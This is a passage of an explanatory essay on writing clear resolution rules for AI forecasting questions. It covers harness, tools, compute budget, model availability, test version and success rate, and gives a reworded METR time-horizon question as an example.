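The difference between models and systems can make the rule for resolving a forecasting question ambiguous. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The median forecast in February 2025 was mid-2030. The question is about a system, so software around the model can count. It also requires a public announcement, which excludes a system that a laboratory keeps secret.

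Many simpler questions leave such details open. Suppose a question asks whether an AI will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra passed that mark in the Provider Adapter but not in the Standard harness, so two honest judges could give opposite answers. A well-written question should settle at least these points:

| Detail | Why it can change the answer |
|---|---|
| Harness | The same model can pass in one harness and fail in another |
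| Tools | A model that can run code may solve a task in a different way from one that can't |
| Budget | More attempts and more tokens usually raise the score |
| Availability | A laboratory's best internal model may be ahead of anything it sells |
| Version of the test | New tasks or corrected grading can move the result |
| Success rate | A system's 80% time horizon is shorter than its 50% one |

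The budget should cover the whole task, including failed attempts and any other models that check the work. If it limited only the price of each answer, a developer could generate a thousand answers and submit the best. A question about unaided AI should also state whether a person may choose among the answers or give hints.

"Will AI reach a 100-hour time horizon by the end of 2027?" leaves nearly all of this open. A better version would be "Will METR publish, by December 31, 2027, an estimated time horizon of at least 100 hours, at a 50% success rate, for a publicly available model?" It would specify the version of METR's task suite, leave the choice of harness to METR, and include a rule for what happens if METR replaces the suite or decides that its tasks can't measure a horizon that long. Without such a rule, the answer could be "no" because the measurement failed, even if the models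 had improved as expected.

Forecasters could also ask the question twice, once with a fixed harness and budget and once allowing any general-purpose harness at any price. If they give a 30% chance to the first version and 70% to the second, they expect much of the progress to come from better software or more inference compute. If both answers are close to 70%, they expect the progress to come mostly from better models.
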